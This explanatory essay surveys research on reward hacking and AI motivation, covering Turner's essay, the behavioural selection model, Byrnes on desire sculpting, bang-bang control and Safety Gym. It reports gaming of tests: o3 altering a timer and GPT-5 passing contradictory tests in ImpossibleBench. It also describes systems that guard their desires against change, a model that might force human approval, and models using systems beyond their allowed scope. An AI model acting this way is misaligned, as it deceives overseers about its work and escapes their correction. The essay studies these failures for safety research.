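He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares only about plans that his mother would *judge* to be hard work. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly biases her judgement, so the second child starts to spend more time near the teacher. If this child became vastly more intelligent, he might find a string of scribbles that would make her give an enormous score to a plan with no work in it. If she added a rule against scribbles, he would look for something else that fools her.

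The first child has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother's judgement, or his own, doesn't get any work done. Turner concludes that an agent's values don't have to withstand every possible input. Two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became far more capable. Turner accepts that an agent may sometimes choose a plan because it has overrated that plan, as in the optimiser's curse. But someone who compares three plans makes smaller mistakes of this kind than someone who searches all possible plans for the highest score.

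However, comparing only three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because the process that generated them may have searched hard for plans with a high score. The agent also decides for itself what counts as being fooled, so it may see a plan that its designers would call a loophole as a clever way to get what it values.

Another objection is that teaching an agent to value diamonds requires people to reward it correctly, even when it has hidden a diamond from the camera. Turner answers that the reward has to be right only in situations the agent meets during training, and only until the agent can protect its own values. That is a much weaker requirement than a grader that no plan could fool. Designers still have to produce the first child rather than the second, and good behaviour in training may not show which one they have.

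### Several motives for the same behaviour

In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that trained agents should not be assumed to pursue reward by definition. But he thought some would very likely seek it in some form, and gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that exploited the automated tests of its code.

Turner's essay is compatible with the evidence of test-cheating if one separates the training process from the network it produces. Training searches for parameters that bring high reward, but the resulting network may pursue reward, pursue something that accompanied reward, or act on a mixture of habits. A commenter suggested that Turner and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had misunderstood each other about this distinction at a workshop. Turner disagreed, because he had understood Bengio to claim that trained policies would keep maximising reward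 in situations outside their training.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account in December 2025. They expect an AI system to have motivations that training selects because of the behaviour they cause. A desire for reward fits this description, but so do a desire to finish the task and many long-term goals that happen to make the system behave well in training.

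For example, three robots may all have learned to keep to 2 metres per second in the aisles, where a sensor measures their speed:

| What the robot pursues | Aisle with a working sensor | Loading bay | Aisle with a broken sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's safety | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Obeying the aisle rule | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Reward | Slow | Fast | Fast |

If training happens only in aisles with working sensors, all three robots get the same reward, so reward alone doesn't favour any of them. The network's structure and its earlier training may still make one motive more likely. John Wentworth, for instance, expects training to favour compact solutions, such as a general problem-solver with a few simple goals, over a large collection of separate habits. Others doubt this, because a collection of habits may be easier to learn and because running a full search for every decision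 wastes computation.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also acknowledges that the original account left out the important possibility that a system might change its motivations by reflecting on them.

### Motives that fit the reward too closely or too loosely

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, considers a hypothetical future system with two learning processes. One improves its knowledge of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to predict reward better. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval brings reward, a system whose desires match the reward function too closely may force people to approve.

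An apparent remedy is to stop adjusting the system's desires at some point while it goes on learning facts. This resembles Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping before a Goodhart drop, but Byrnes thinks a single stopping time would be too crude. In the hospital warehouse, the first part of training improved the true reward, so stopping could preserve that improvement. Byrnes doubts that early training always helps. The feedback comes from people's annoyance, which depends on whether they notice being misled, so he expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", and thus to have the wrong desire from the first update.

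Blocking only some updates to a system's desires might work better. A person may avoid cigarettes to prevent a craving from forming, and an AI system could avoid situations that would change its desires. Byrnes suggests that compassion also depends on selective updating, since people learn it from others who are physically present but mostly don't unlearn it when they think about people who are absent. A system that protects its desires this way will protect bad desires just as effectively as good ones.

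Desires that fit the reward too loosely are hard to predict, because they depend on what the system happened to learn first. Byrnes sees a more serious problem in their reliance on vague concepts such as "human flourishing", since new technology may create cases where the different parts of such a concept conflict. People facing a new case can consult their own moral reactions, but the system may lack them. One commenter replied that language models already reason about unfamiliar moral cases fairly well, using what they absorbed from human culture. Byrnes countered that much of what looks unfamiliar, such as science-fiction scenarios, is already in the text the models learned from.

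Byrnes doesn't offer a way out of the dilemma. The more closely training fits a system to its reward function, the more the system resembles the optimiser in the theorems, so one can at least look for loopholes in the constraints by studying that function. A looser fit makes this analysis less informative but doesn't make the system safe.

### Motors at full power

Trained agents most clearly resemble the geometry when they control simulated robots. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues investigated why agents trained to control continuous movements often choose actions at the edges of the permitted range. A joint may be able to apply any torque from full power one way to full power the other, but the trained agent keeps switching between the two extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control.

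In "Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?" (Seyde et al., 2021), agents could choose only the two extremes in each action dimension, instead of sampling from the usual bell-shaped distribution. These agents matched the best existing methods on several standard benchmarks, even though they could not choose a moderate torque.

This follows from the one-step argument about gradients. Suppose that applying torque u, between −1 and 1, adds bu to the robot's expected return, and that an effort penalty subtracts cu². If c is 0, the return is linear in u, so full power is best whenever b isn't zero. A penalty changes this only if it is large enough. If b is 0.6 and c is 0.5, the best torque is b/(2c) = 0.6, which is inside the limits. If c is only 0.1, the formula gives 3, which is outside the limits, so the robot still uses full power.

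These results show that trained networks, and not just ideal planners, can end up at a limit. But the limit here is the motor's range, which the designers wanted the robot to use. The restricted agents show only that extreme actions are enough for a high score on those benchmarks, not that every unrestricted agent will choose them. Exploration can itself favour extremes, so Seyde and colleagues also trained agents by imitation. Constant switching at full power would waste energy and wear out the joints of a real robot, but many simulated rewards don't penalise either effect.

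### Costs measured against a limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against a limit that designers wrote for safety. Robots move to targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The simulator records reward and safety cost separately, and the experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per run.

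Agents trained on reward alone scored well but went far over the allowance. Agents with an adjustable penalty stayed close to it on average but earned less reward. A third method, constrained policy optimisation, is designed to keep agents within the allowance at every update, but its approximations often left them over it.

We would expect a binding constraint to produce an average near the limit. The adjustable penalty also helps to bring the average there, because the penalty falls whenever the agent has allowance to spare. Still, the agents could have stayed below the limit if using more of the allowance had brought no extra reward. So the results suggest that the limit was binding, but they don't show that the agents were searching for gaps in it.

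They also don't show that the limit achieved its purpose. A limit on the average still allows occasional runs with very high costs. The simulator counts only the hazards its designers listed, so an agent could meet the limit exactly while doing something dangerous that they didn't list.

### Language models that break stated rules

People often state limits for language models in the instructions. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, described several violations of such limits in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it altered the timer so that the program appeared fast.

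METR found cheating in 39 of o3's 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at HCAST, a broader set. METR thought this was probably because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function. This fits the idea that a search exploits whatever gaps it can find, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

Telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way had almost no effect. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its conduct matched what the user wanted, it said no, so a failure to understand the rule doesn't explain the result. But o3's knowledge of the rule isn't enough to identify what it was pursuing instead.

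*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating on programming tasks whose automatic tests were altered to contradict the written specification. No honest solution could pass, so every pass meant that the model had violated the specification. On one version of the tasks, built from real software repositories, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rates varied with the wording of the instructions and the model's access to the tests. They are a precise measure of cheating on these tasks, but they don't show how often models cheat when an honest solution exists.

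Turner doesn't accept findings of this kind as evidence against his essay. Commenting as TurnTrout on another study of reward hacking, he said the model was optimising for things such as passing the tests, which he distinguishes from optimising for reward. He had once drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, then decided the essay had never been about exploiting specifications.

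The distinction between pursuing reward and trying to pass tests is sound, but it gives little assurance that a constraint will hold. A model whose goal is to pass tests will look for gaps in them, whether or not it also pursues reward. However, a model that pursued reward might tamper with the system that delivers it, while a model that had learned to pass tests might behave normally wherever there was no test to pass.

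Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the number of working hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are poor guides to the model's ability. The spread between the estimates doesn't show how often the model cheated or why.

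None of these cases shows that a penalty in the reward function caused the model to break a rule. An instruction is text that a model receives, whereas a penalty is part of the calculation that changes its parameters during training. The model may never have lost reward for breaking that rule, or training may have rewarded similar shortcuts by mistake. To test whether a penalty pushes behaviour towards a neighbouring loophole, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the penalty, then compare how often each copy uses the loophole. If both used it equally often, the penalty would have failed to cover the loophole but wouldn't have made the model use it more.

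Suppose a developer tells a model which systems it may use, and tests show that the model sometimes uses others. The developer would know that the instruction wasn't enough to keep the model within scope, but not why. The model might have misjudged which systems were allowed, learned to put finishing the task first, or been rewarded in training for using systems outside that scope. These causes call for different remedies.
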